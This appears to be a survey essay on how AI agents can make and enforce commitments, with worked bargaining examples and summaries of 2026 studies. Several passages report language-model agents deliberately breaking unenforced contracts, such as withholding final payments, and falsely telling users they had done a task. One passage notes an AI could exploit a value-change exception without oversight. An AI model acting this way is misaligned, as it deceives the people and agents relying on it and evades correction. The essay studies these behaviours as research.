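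A well-designed mechanism can rule out some failures. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) proves that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. *Solving dilemma games with evolving conditional commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) studies binding conditional commitments that can sustain Pareto optimality in a broad class of dilemmas without a central authority. But A and B cannot use efficiency to choose between payments of 2 and 5, because moving from either to the other makes one of them worse off. Commitments can even sustain bad outcomes. Bastianello and Ismail note that with four or more players, every combination of actions is an equilibrium if conflicting commitments give everyone the worst payoff in the game.

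### Commitment races

If one agent can commit first and show the other that it has done so, they avoid a clash, but each does better by going first. If A binds itself to pay barely more than 1.5, B's best reply is to accept, and A expects almost 3.45 instead of the 3.225 it would get from the Nash solution. If B goes first and insists on almost 6, B expects nearly 4.8 instead of 3.9. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other can, even before it has thought the matter through.

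Commitment is dangerous when both agents commit before either finds out what the other has done. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may bind their successors before seeing that the demands add up to 120%.

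To avoid a clash, each AI could make its demand revocable if it meets an incompatible one. But this gives its rival a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a demand that it cannot revoke. B could also try to discourage A from racing by committing in advance to reject any low offer, however early A makes it. That works only if A learns of B's commitment in time, so it moves the race to an earlier stage.

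### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on how to divide the gains may still agree to make a clash less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people may not know how their representatives will play, but they can sometimes change the instructions so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as before. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

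To use the lottery, the agents must agree on each side's chance of winning, and they may not agree if both are as optimistic as the litigants who could not settle.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a method that does not require agreement on probabilities. Each agent submits a program with a default way of bargaining. If both programs allow renegotiation, they first work out what their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and its list may depend on the other's. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome that is efficient among those on both lists. Otherwise, they carry out the defaults. In this way, the two assistants that insisted on different slots could agree on slot 3, which gives each employer 1 instead of 0.

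Under certain assumptions, no agent has a reason to avoid using such a program, and if all the agents use one, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-efficient outcomes. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an online summary of this work, gives the example of two nations dividing territory worth 100, where a war would reduce each nation's payoff by 50. The worst efficient outcome for either nation is to concede all the territory and get 0, so the programs guarantee each nation at least 0.

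A nation risks little by accepting this guarantee because the nation adds to its list only outcomes that give its rival no more than the guaranteed minimum, or no more than the rival would have got anyway. If it offered more, it might get a worse deal against a rival that would have conceded more. For the same reason, the method cannot guarantee a fully efficient deal.

The guarantee does not benefit A and B, because their safe jobs already pay as much as the worst deal either would accept. The guarantee matters most when a failed negotiation destroys something.

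The proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, know all the payoffs and can verify one another's commitments perfectly. Each must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This last assumption is questionable because the prospect of renegotiation can encourage larger demands. Suppose a nation is certain to get half the territory if it asks for half. If refusal means war, demanding all of it is worthwhile only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If renegotiation replaces war with a payoff of 0, the rival need only be more than half likely to yield. A rival that foresees this may refuse to renegotiate.

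The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. It considers the condition that an agent's demands must not depend on whether its partner takes part in the improvement, and a stricter condition that they must not depend even on whether the agent expects its partner to take part. The agenda also covers surrogate goals, in which an agent starts to care about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead of what matters. Threats then do less damage if they are carried out. Surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before any other bargaining commitments.

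The planned work includes testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, studying what else might make AI systems unable to use them, and preparing to hand some of this research to AI. For example, if a developer forbids an AI from ever changing its values without human approval, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal when nobody can be reached. The Center suggests an exception for that case and expects it to add little risk. But an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could exploit the exception, and nobody could be reached to check.

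### Checking the code and certifying the outcome

All of these schemes assume that agents can verify commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent must show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour, since A could send B the matching program and run something else. Sharing code may also expose private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect one another and report only the results. If a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

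Most current AI agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights rather than readable instructions. Lin and colleagues argue that giving one network another's weights as input is impractical, because there are so many and they have no clear meaning to the network receiving them. Their agents instead write their strategies as source code, which a language model then reads and responds to. This helps only if the agent follows its own code, and a language model can misread code written to mislead it.

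A and B need much less than a full understanding of each other. B does not have to know how A thinks if a short program controls the 2 and A cannot alter it. Promises about how an agent will behave over months of work are harder, because no short program can capture them.

Secure hardware can help stop an agent from swapping its code after inspection. Schlegel and Sun describe trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that the computer's owner cannot read or tamper with. The chip can also prove to outsiders which code is running inside it, or that a model's weights match a known fingerprint. They report that the protection slows recent Nvidia processors by no more than 7%. However, attackers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. The proof identifies a model but does not show what the model will do, and it does not stop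 the owner from switching the machine off. If an agent uses this hardware to commit to a payment, the payment is secure only if the agent has no other way to move the money.

Schlegel and Sun are mainly interested in using this hardware for commitments to forget. A copy of B could read A's confidential sales report inside the sealed area, decide whether to make a deal, and lose all memory of the report if it declined. This would let A and B compare evidence before signing anything.

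Someone must also certify which contingency occurred. A blockchain program cannot observe demand, so it relies on a reporter. If the promised payment is 2, A would pay up to 2 for a false report of high demand, and B would pay up to 2 for a false report of low demand. The reporter must therefore stand to lose more than 2 by lying, and more if the agents agree on a larger payment.

Even honest mistakes reduce the gain. Suppose the reporter gets demand wrong 10% of the time, whatever demand turns out to be. A then expects to pay 18% of the time instead of 10%, and B expects to receive the payment 42% of the time instead of 40%. The range of payments that benefit both narrows from 1.5–6 to about 1.43–3.33, so A would reject the Nash solution's original payment of 3.75.

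Large payments also give B a reason to influence what the reporter sees. B earns 4 from the project if demand is high and only the promised payment if it is low. With a payment of 5, B would do better if the product failed, and an agent that helps to make and sell the product may be able to make it fail. With any payment below 4, B still wants the project to succeed.

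## What becomes of the plan when no one can enforce it

A promises to pay B 2 if they run the project and demand is low. A deposit, a court or a program that controls the money could enforce this promise. Without any of these, B has to decide whether to rely on it.

If B thinks A will pay with probability *q*, joining is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2*q* = 2.4 + 0.8*q* to B. This is at least the 3 B would get from its safe job only if *q* is at least 75%. In a single encounter, B has no reason to be that confident unless it thinks A would pay on principle, as some theories of rationality recommend.

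### Repeating the project

If the firms face the same choice every month, and B will never work with A again if A breaks its promise, A has to weigh the 2 it owes against the cooperation it would lose. Economists measure patience by the discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. δ is lower for an agent that is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon.

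By A's estimate, each round of the project is worth 3.4, or 0.4 more than the safe job. If its beliefs never change, A pays when

2 ≤ 0.4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.4 · δ/(1 − δ).

This requires δ/(1 − δ) to be at least 5, so δ must be at least 5/6. A larger promise is harder to keep, because A owes more and gains less from each future round. The Nash bargaining solution's payment of 3.75 requires a discount factor of about 94%, while the smallest payment B would accept, 1.5, requires 77%.

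The agents must also not know which round will be the last. If they both know, A will not pay in that round, so B will not join it. A then has no future cooperation to lose by refusing to pay in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

B may not know how patient A is. Suppose B's own discount factor is 5/6 and it thinks A either always pays or never does. If A always pays, B gains an extra 0.2 every round, worth 1.2 in total. If A never pays, B loses 0.6 a round until demand is first low, when B finds out and leaves. This loss also averages 1.2, so B needs to be only 50% sure that A will pay, not 75%.

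Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, proves a more general result of this kind. In one example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. A player with a discount factor of at least 1/3 should do this if it thinks the chance that its partner is doing the same is at least

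(1 − δ) / (2δ).

That is 50% when δ is 0.5 and less than 6% when δ is 0.9. Maor shows that it is enough to check each player's patience and its confidence that the other will cooperate, whether or not the players have a common prior. There is no need to check what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on. But Maor assumes the players know what cooperation is worth, which A and B are still finding out.

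### When the agents learn from what happens

The figure of 5/6 depends on the assumption that A still expects to gain 0.4 a round after seeing low demand. Suppose instead that both agents treat the chance of high demand as unknown and update their estimates after each round. A Beta distribution, the standard way to represent such beliefs, works like a tally of high and low rounds. A starts with Beta(9, 1), as if it had already seen nine high rounds and one low one, and B starts with Beta(6, 4). Their initial estimates are therefore 90% and 60%, as before, and each new round adds one to either the high or the low count.

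If demand is low in the first round, A's estimate falls to 9/11, or 82%, and B's to 6/11, or 55%. For another round with a promised payment of *t* to be worthwhile, A needs

4 × 9/11 − (2/11)*t* ≥ 3, so *t* ≤ 1.5,

and B needs

4 × 6/11 + (5/11)*t* ≥ 3, so *t* ≥ 1.8.

No payment satisfies both.

| | A's estimate | B's estimate | Payments that benefit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 6 |
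| After one round of high demand | 91% | 64% | 1.25 to 7 |
| After one round of low demand | 82% | 55% | None |

Cooperation therefore ends after a low round whether or not A pays, so A has no future cooperation to protect when its payment is due. A would not pay however patient it was. After a high round, A has more to lose than before, but it owes nothing. B can work this out beforehand, so it declines to join.

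This illustration ignores the value of running the project to learn about demand. A payment of 1.8 would cost A only about 0.05 in the next round. A might accept that, since it still thinks there is a 76% chance that demand is high often enough for the project to beat the safe job. But A would pay what it owes only if that prospect were worth 2.

A repeated promise is also safer between agents that learn slowly. If each agent's opinion rested on ten times as much evidence, one low round would lower A's estimate only to 89%. A would then pay if its discount factor were at least about 85%, assuming that nothing later changed its mind.

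A promise based on disagreement usually falls due when the evidence has gone against the payer's view, so the difficulty doesn't depend on these numbers. Insurance between agents who agree on well-established odds avoids this problem, because one fire need not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Standard results about repeated games offer limited help here. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (2018) describes a folk theorem for players who learn about their situation as they play. It assumes that, whatever the truth turns out to be, there is a range of outcomes in which every player does better than their threat point. A and B's project doesn't meet that assumption, because if demand is high less than 75% of the time, the safe jobs are the best they can do together.

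### Agreements that hold without an enforcer

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it at every step. The economist Lester Telser analysed such agreements in 1980. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall later applied the idea to a firm that insures a worker against risk when neither can commit to staying, and Narayana Kocherlakota applied it to a whole economy.

When the parties have the same beliefs, the best self-enforcing plan keeps their weights fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, until one of them would rather leave. The plan then raises that party's weight just enough to make it stay. Laczó (2015) tested such a model on data from three Indian villages where households help each other when their incomes fall. The model, which let households differ in risk tolerance, fitted their consumption better than models in which everyone keeps their promises or everyone has the same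 risk tolerance.

Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, add different beliefs. Their agents share an uncertain supply of goods forever, but each can walk away at any time and live on its own income. A plan is enforceable if no agent would ever prefer, by its current beliefs, to walk away. For two agents, they show that the weights in the best enforceable plan usually move as in Critch and Russell's theorem, towards the agent that assigned the higher probability to what happened. If this would push an agent's weight below the minimum at which it would stay, the weight stops at that minimum.

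Suppose Alice and Bob share a divisible cake every day. They have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, and each stays 90% sure of the same colour as before. For simplicity, suppose either would leave if their share fell below 20%. The first two cakes are red and the third is green.

| Alice's share | Day 1, red | Day 2, red | Day 3, green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding plan | 90% | 99% | 90% |
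| Self-enforcing plan | 80% | 80% | 31% |

Alice's early success still protects her on the third day under the binding plan, but most of it no longer counts under the self-enforcing plan, because her weight stopped rising at 80%. In Beker and Espino's model, the freedom to leave ensures that someone with inaccurate beliefs always keeps some share, as would a minimum weight that owners might adopt out of fairness. The freedom to leave also rules out the larger bets that both wanted at the start. Beker and Espino report that, for a large class of different priors, the best enforceable plan for two agents is never Pareto-optimal among all plans.

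Beker and Espino also fitted the model to US data. One agent had correct beliefs, and the other was permanently too pessimistic about how long economic expansions last. The model reproduced two patterns in stock returns, which tend to continue in the same direction for a few quarters and then reverse. They chose the pessimist's beliefs to match the first pattern, so only the reversal tests the model.

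The agents in that model usually have something to lose by leaving, because they also insure each other against swings in income. A and B have no such insurance to lose after a low round. They might keep their promises more reliably if they tied the project to other business that both would still value after bad news about demand.

How much an agent loses by leaving also depends on where it can go. In *Trust in Risk Sharing* (Cole, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), an agent that leaves one risk-sharing arrangement can join another. A would lose nothing by cheating B if it could find an equally good partner the next month. Even with fixed beliefs and perfect patience, A would pay only if cheating shut it out of such deals for at least five rounds, since each round is worth 0.4 to it.

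### Partial enforcement and renegotiation

An enforcer that can secure only part of the payment may still help. Suppose A deposits 1 of the promised 2 with a third party. A can then gain only 1 by breaking its promise, so with fixed beliefs it needs a discount factor of 5/7 instead of 5/6. With the learning agents, the prospect of future rounds gives A no reason to pay the rest after a low round, so B will join only if the deposit is at least 1.5.

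Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, studies an insurance platform that can hold part of a customer's income in escrow. Escrow reduces the problem of customers walking away and in some cases makes full insurance possible. It does not help when customers can hide their income. Similarly, a deposit would not help B if only A could see whether demand was low.

An adviser with no power over anybody's money can sometimes sustain cooperation, even in a single encounter. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* gives the example of two prisoners who share a lawyer. The lawyer meets them in a random order while each decides whether to confess, and advises silence unless the other prisoner has already confessed. A prisoner who hears this advice doesn't know whether the other has decided yet. Suppose each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess,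 while a prisoner who confesses alone gets 4. A prisoner who ignores the advice is equally likely to get 4, by moving second, or 1, by moving first. That averages 2.5, so both stay silent. The method works only on someone who might be moving first. When its payment falls due, A knows that B has already joined, so no adviser can create this doubt.

Renegotiation weakens threats because carrying them out usually hurts both sides. Suppose A defaults and beliefs are fixed. B would lose 0.2 a round if the project ended, so A can suggest that they ignore the default and start again. If A expects B to agree, A has no reason to pay in the first place.

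B could instead demand the missed payment with interest before it resumes. When the discount factor is 5/6, the debt grows to 2.4 by the next round, which is exactly what renewed cooperation is worth to A. If B can insist on this, A still needs a discount factor of at least 5/6 to keep its promise, and B profits from the penalty, so it has no reason to waive it. If the agents would evenly split the gains from restarting, A would have to pay only 0.6, so it would need a discount factor of at least 20/21, about 95%, to keep its promise. If a low round has persuaded both agents to stop, A has no reason to pay anything to resume.

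### Agents that reason alike

Some agents might cooperate without any threat because they think in the same way. For example, two copies of one program in separate rooms might each gain by defecting whatever the other did, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The copies will almost certainly make the same choice. Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what others will do, therefore recommends cooperating.

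*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies this idea to agents so far apart in the universe that they can neither communicate nor affect one another. They have different goals, and each cares about what happens everywhere. Each can either pursue only its own goals or adopt a compromise that also serves the others' goals. An agent that compromises takes its choice as evidence that agents of its own type will do the same, which sets back its goals, and that agents of the other type will compromise too, which advances them.

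With a very large number of agents, only the choices made elsewhere matter much to any one of them. Suppose there are two types, and each agent thinks that any other agent belongs to the other type with probability *r*. If an agent's utility is the square root of the resources spent on its goals, the Nash compromise improves on acting separately by

√(1 − 2r(1 − r)) / (1 − r) − 1.

The table compares this with a case in which utility is logarithmic and each agent has a billion units of resources.

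| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain, square-root utility | Gain, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

For small probabilities, halving the probability cuts the square-root gain to roughly a quarter, because the agent both expects less help and finds it worthwhile to offer less. The logarithmic gain falls more slowly, since the first few units spent on a goal are worth much more than later ones. Doubts about whether the other agents reason the same way also reduce the gain.

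Treutlein assumes a common prior and warns that dropping it might reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis". Similar reasoning also does not determine which plan the agents should follow, because in Treutlein's model any plan that every type likes at least as well as acting separately can be an equilibrium. The agents must therefore all somehow expect the same compromise.

The argument gives A little reason to pay. B has already joined, so A's decision is no longer evidence about whether B will. Paying might be evidence that other agents like A pay their debts, but that benefits A only if some of them owe it money. Similarity is more useful to B, which could predict A's behaviour by asking what it would do in A's place. This can work even though they disagree about demand, provided they reason alike about promises.

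Similar agents may also cooperate for other reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that an agent might help a copy because they share a goal, or because it cares about the copy's success for its own sake. If their interests conflict, the first kind of agent should stop helping and the second should continue. A and B want different things once payment is due, so B cannot infer much about whether A will pay its debt from seeing A cooperate with its copies.

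### Reputation when agents can be copied or replaced

If other firms hear about a default, A may lose future partners even if B can do nothing to it. Reputation would then replace B's threat to stop cooperating. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) summarises a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that an undeserved reputation cannot last indefinitely if partners see imperfect but sufficiently informative signs of an agent's behaviour, because they eventually learn what kind of agent it is. In the paper's own model, partners see everything but may never learn this, because different kinds of agent can behave identically, though partners can still predict what the agent will do, which is what they need to know.

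A promise like A's produces such evidence slowly, because A owes something only when demand is low. By A's own estimate, there is a 35% chance that ten projects in a row would have high demand. A could then advertise ten projects without a default, even though it had never owed anyone anything.

A good reputation can also make cheating more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat its clients, drop its name and start again. The better its reputation, the more business it attracts. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of business in each round, while a cheat takes a share θ of the business once. If reputations change slowly and the agent has posted no security, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat when

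θ > f / (1 − δ).

In the simulations, the fee is 0.06 and an agent that cheats can take 0.7. At a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6 per unit of business, less than the gain from cheating, so a more trusted agent is more tempted to cheat. At 0.95 it is worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent more reliable.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake that the agent loses if it cheats. In the case with a discount factor of 0.9, a stake equal to 20% of the business would reduce the cheat's gain from 0.7 to 0.5. If tying up that money costs the agent 2% of the stake each round, honest work is still worth 0.56, and a better reputation no longer adds to the temptation. A stake that is expensive to maintain works less well because it makes honesty less profitable.

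In their simulations, agents generally cheated in fewer situations when cheating forced them to start again under a new name than when they could keep their old name with a lower score. A long record can be worth keeping even with one terrible review. But the model's clients respond only to an agent's reputation and do not consider whether a highly rated agent is about to exploit it by cheating. More careful clients might limit how much business they gave any one agent.

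Having to start again under a new name punishes an agent only if building a reputation takes time or money. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a system of public blockchain registries where AI agents can sign up and collect ratings. On the three blockchains they studied, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being fake accounts under common control. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was less than six cents. After the researchers removed the suspicious reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid feedback left. These registries had been open for only a few months, so the figures may reflect their design more than what reputation could achieve.

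Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that the operator of an agent built on a language model can replace its model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name. A firm could build a good record with one model and then switch to another. It could also delete an agent with a bad record and start a new one. Someone else could copy a trusted agent and modify the copy. An agent also may not learn from punishment if its operator can erase its memory.

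Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman and Resnick on markets where anyone can get a new name for free. In such markets, no arrangement does better than making every newcomer "pay dues" by putting up with distrust at first. For A to have a reason to pay 2, the dues would have to cost every newcomer, honest or not, at least 2. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is the wrong tool for these agents, and favour rules that restrict and monitor what they do in advance.

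Their case against relying on an agent's name is convincing, but they go too far in tracing the conditions for reputation to having a body that persists and suffers. Firms have no bodies, yet they protect their reputations because they expect to lose business otherwise. A needs only to give enough weight to what a default would cost its firm. It does not have to feel shame or remember its last default.

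That depends on what A values, as Perrault and Wilder's discussion of identity suggests. Suppose the firm deletes each copy of A after one project. A copy that cares only about its own project effectively has a discount factor of zero and will not pay. A copy that cares about the firm's profits has the firm's discount factor, even though it will be deleted before the next project. If many copies share the firm's name, each also has more to lose, because one default could lose business for all of them.

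B could therefore ask who is responsible for A. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity system that checks which model is running and how it behaves, gives the agent a cryptographic identity, and records who is liable for its actions. The technical checks would make it harder to swap models unnoticed, but they would not show whether a model keeps its promises. Liability would protect B better, because A's firm could not escape a debt by deleting the agent that incurred it. But someone would have to be able to make the firm pay, and A's promise would then be enforceable again.

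## What language-model agents do with promises and contracts

If A and B deal only once and nobody can penalise A for breaking its promise, B should join the project only if it thinks A is at least 75% likely to keep that promise. When the agents are language models, B could base its estimate on how such models behave. Since late 2025, researchers have tested them on keeping promises, negotiating contracts and reading one another's code.

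### Promises that nobody enforces

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game in which two copies of the same model try to cross a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player that reaches the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. The players can exchange promises to supply chips for some of each other's later moves, but either may fail to hand over a promised chip when its partner reaches the square.

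Across 80 boards and six models, players on average failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The table shows how often each model paid, and what B would expect from the project if A kept its promise at that rate. B's safe job pays 3.

| Model | Promised payments made | B expects from joining |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 3.19 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 87% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 3.02 |
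| Qwen-3-235B | 61% | 2.89 |
| LLaMA Scout | 47% | 2.78 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 6% | 2.45 |

B should join only with the first three. These rates are a rough guide. Some players failed to pay only because they had run out of chips, and every model except GPT-4.1 played each board just once. All six models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Newer models are not reliably more trustworthy. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation called ContractSim. In its main setting, a customer buys meals from a caterer over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. Ingredient prices vary, stock spoils and some supplies never arrive. Nobody enforces the contract, and each agent's instructions are simply to maximise its utility.

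To test whether the models would keep their side of a contract, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 ready-made contracts and a partner program that complied for as long as they did. Gemini 3.6 Flash as caterer broke the contract first least often, in 16% of games, and GPT-5.6 Sol as customer did so most often, in 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all its meals, much like A keeping its 2 after B has done its share of the work. The model ended up about 6% better off than a customer program that followed the contract.

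Bad luck explains few of these breaches. A caterer program that always tried to comply failed in only 3% of games, and the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. A preliminary AI-assisted reading of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering meals once the remaining payments would no longer cover its ingredients.

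Instructions made a large difference. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less. Keeping the contract cannot explain the whole loss, because caterers that received both messages earned much less than the rule-following program. These results give B only limited reassurance, because A's firm writes A's instructions and profits if A defaults. B would need some way to verify what the firm has told A.

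Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured broken promises in six simple games with three to five players. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate here but the worst record of any model in CT-Bench, so B cannot safely assume that a rate measured in one situation will hold in another.

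The models broke promises 73% of the time when they could gain without lowering the group's welfare, compared with 38% when their gain came at the group's expense. For example, if a game needs only one volunteer and two players have offered, one of them can withdraw without harming the group. But if the group's welfare is its total payoff, A's default would also count as harmless, because it moves 2 from B to A and leaves the total unchanged.

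Neither Shi's team nor Sajja's tested promises that the models had made themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is plausible, but a model might treat an announcement it never chose as less binding. An AI judge that scored the models' reasoning found that most models usually broke promises with little sign of noticing. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models pursue payoffs without reflection, but it could equally mean that the models did not regard the announcements as promises.

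### Promises the agent could never keep

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that agrees to send a reminder tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes to it. They gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. Without tools or any information about when they would next run, four small models made an impossible promise, or falsely reported that they had already done the job, in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, mainly because it usually said it could not help or told users how to arrange the task themselves.

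Telling the small models what they could not do reduced their failures to 25%, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. A stricter instruction to use the right tool or decline reduced failures without tools to about 5%, but it also made models with a scheduler refuse more requests that they could have carried out. The most effective remedy was a checking program that flagged bad replies and prompted the model to rewrite them, which reduced failures without tools to about 3%. However, the same program scored the results, and human reviewers found that it flagged too many replies. If every reply on which they and the program disagreed was a false alarm, the original failure rate would be closer to 31.5%.

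These were promises to users, not to other agents. B would face the same problem if A promised 2 without access to any money, or if A's firm planned to shut A down before demand was known. B can check for this before signing, because it depends on A's tools and running schedule and not on what A will later want.

### Refusing to rely on the other side

B declines in the one-off version of the project because it foresees that A will not pay. The newest models in these studies reason in the same way. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a buyer and a seller who meet once. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product, raising its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing.

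An option contract can solve this problem by giving the buyer the right to buy at $15,000 and ruling out a sale at any other price. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, and the seller then makes a profit of $7,000. If the buyer may instead ignore the option and offer a lower price, the seller is no better protected than without a contract.

In the main games, sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the binding option. They never did so in the 864 games with a renegotiable option, no contract, or a non-binding suggested price. By contrast, human sellers in an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz invested in 67% of pairs with the renegotiable option and 42% of pairs without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, even if it does not force either to comply.

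The models' caution was justified, because when Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit hardly changed the sellers' choices, and neither did removing the statement that the deal was a one-off.

The models acting as sellers made investment choices that matched their incentives. When they set the price themselves and had no contract, all of them adapted the product, since charging $22,000 would leave them with $14,000 instead of $10,000. With the renegotiable option, none did, because the buyer could insist on paying $15,000, which would leave the seller only $7,000.

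Two such models would probably not carry out A and B's project unless something secured the payment, even where two people might have taken the risk. But the experiment involved a single deal with every payoff stated, so it does not show how the same models would treat a long-standing partner.

### Which arrangements help

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation. Six models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulated population whose users gradually switch to the models that earn most.

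| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, the partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, a mediator, a contract and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in these games in theory, but reputation did far worse than the rest in practice, and showing the models more history made it less effective. Repetition worked much better, though each round had only an 80% chance of leading to another. If beliefs are fixed, A will pay B what it owes only if A's discount factor is at least 5/6, so an 80% chance of continuing would not be enough.

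When the models could use a mediator or a contract, they drafted the proposals themselves and voted on which to use. A contract can make cooperating in each player's own interest. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the contract makes a defector give the other player 1.5, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models generally justified their choices by self-interest, so they did not need to care about one another to cooperate.

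Gains under contracts were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. A firm might therefore want a contract but not want its own agent to negotiate it.

Researchers tried such contracts before language-model agents were common. In a 2024 paper, Andreas Haupt and colleagues used formal contracts to reduce conflicts between individual and group interests among reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Wyse and colleagues explain that these programs could bargain only over a number in a contract whose form was fixed. An earlier extension to the video game Minecraft was also limited to changing the programs' rewards, whereas language models can propose the terms themselves.

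In CT-Bench, the most useful contracts were ones a computer could carry out. The players negotiated which squares each would supply chips for. A separate model then wrote the agreement in a structured form, and if both players accepted it, the game moved the chips automatically. A player that had too few chips to keep the contract scored zero. With these contracts, the players' joint reward averaged 0.89 of the maximum, up from 0.77 without a contract.

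On boards where each player needed chips from the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a contract in code. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and a judge model decided at each turn whether it covered a move, both finished in only 46% of games.

Under both natural-language and coded contracts, the players agreed to cover about 2.6 squares per game, although together they needed four. To finish, they usually had to make further trades, but they accepted only half as many under natural-language contracts as under coded ones. When they turned down a further trade, they cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% of the time under coded ones. Players with natural-language contracts seem to have relied on a vague agreement to cover more than it did.

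Enforcement also did not ensure that both players gained. On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for more in return for its help, but often accepted an even exchange. When players could instead promise points from their final scores, the deals on these boards were often one-sided, and in 39% of them only one player was due to receive anything.

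### Contracts that leave out what might go wrong

A joint plan for A and B has to specify what happens if demand is low, because B would not join without that clause. ContractSim suggests that language models often leave such clauses out. Sajja and colleagues had every pairing of their three models, in both roles, negotiate three times in each of six environments. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and their contracts were close to the best available where supplies and prices were predictable.

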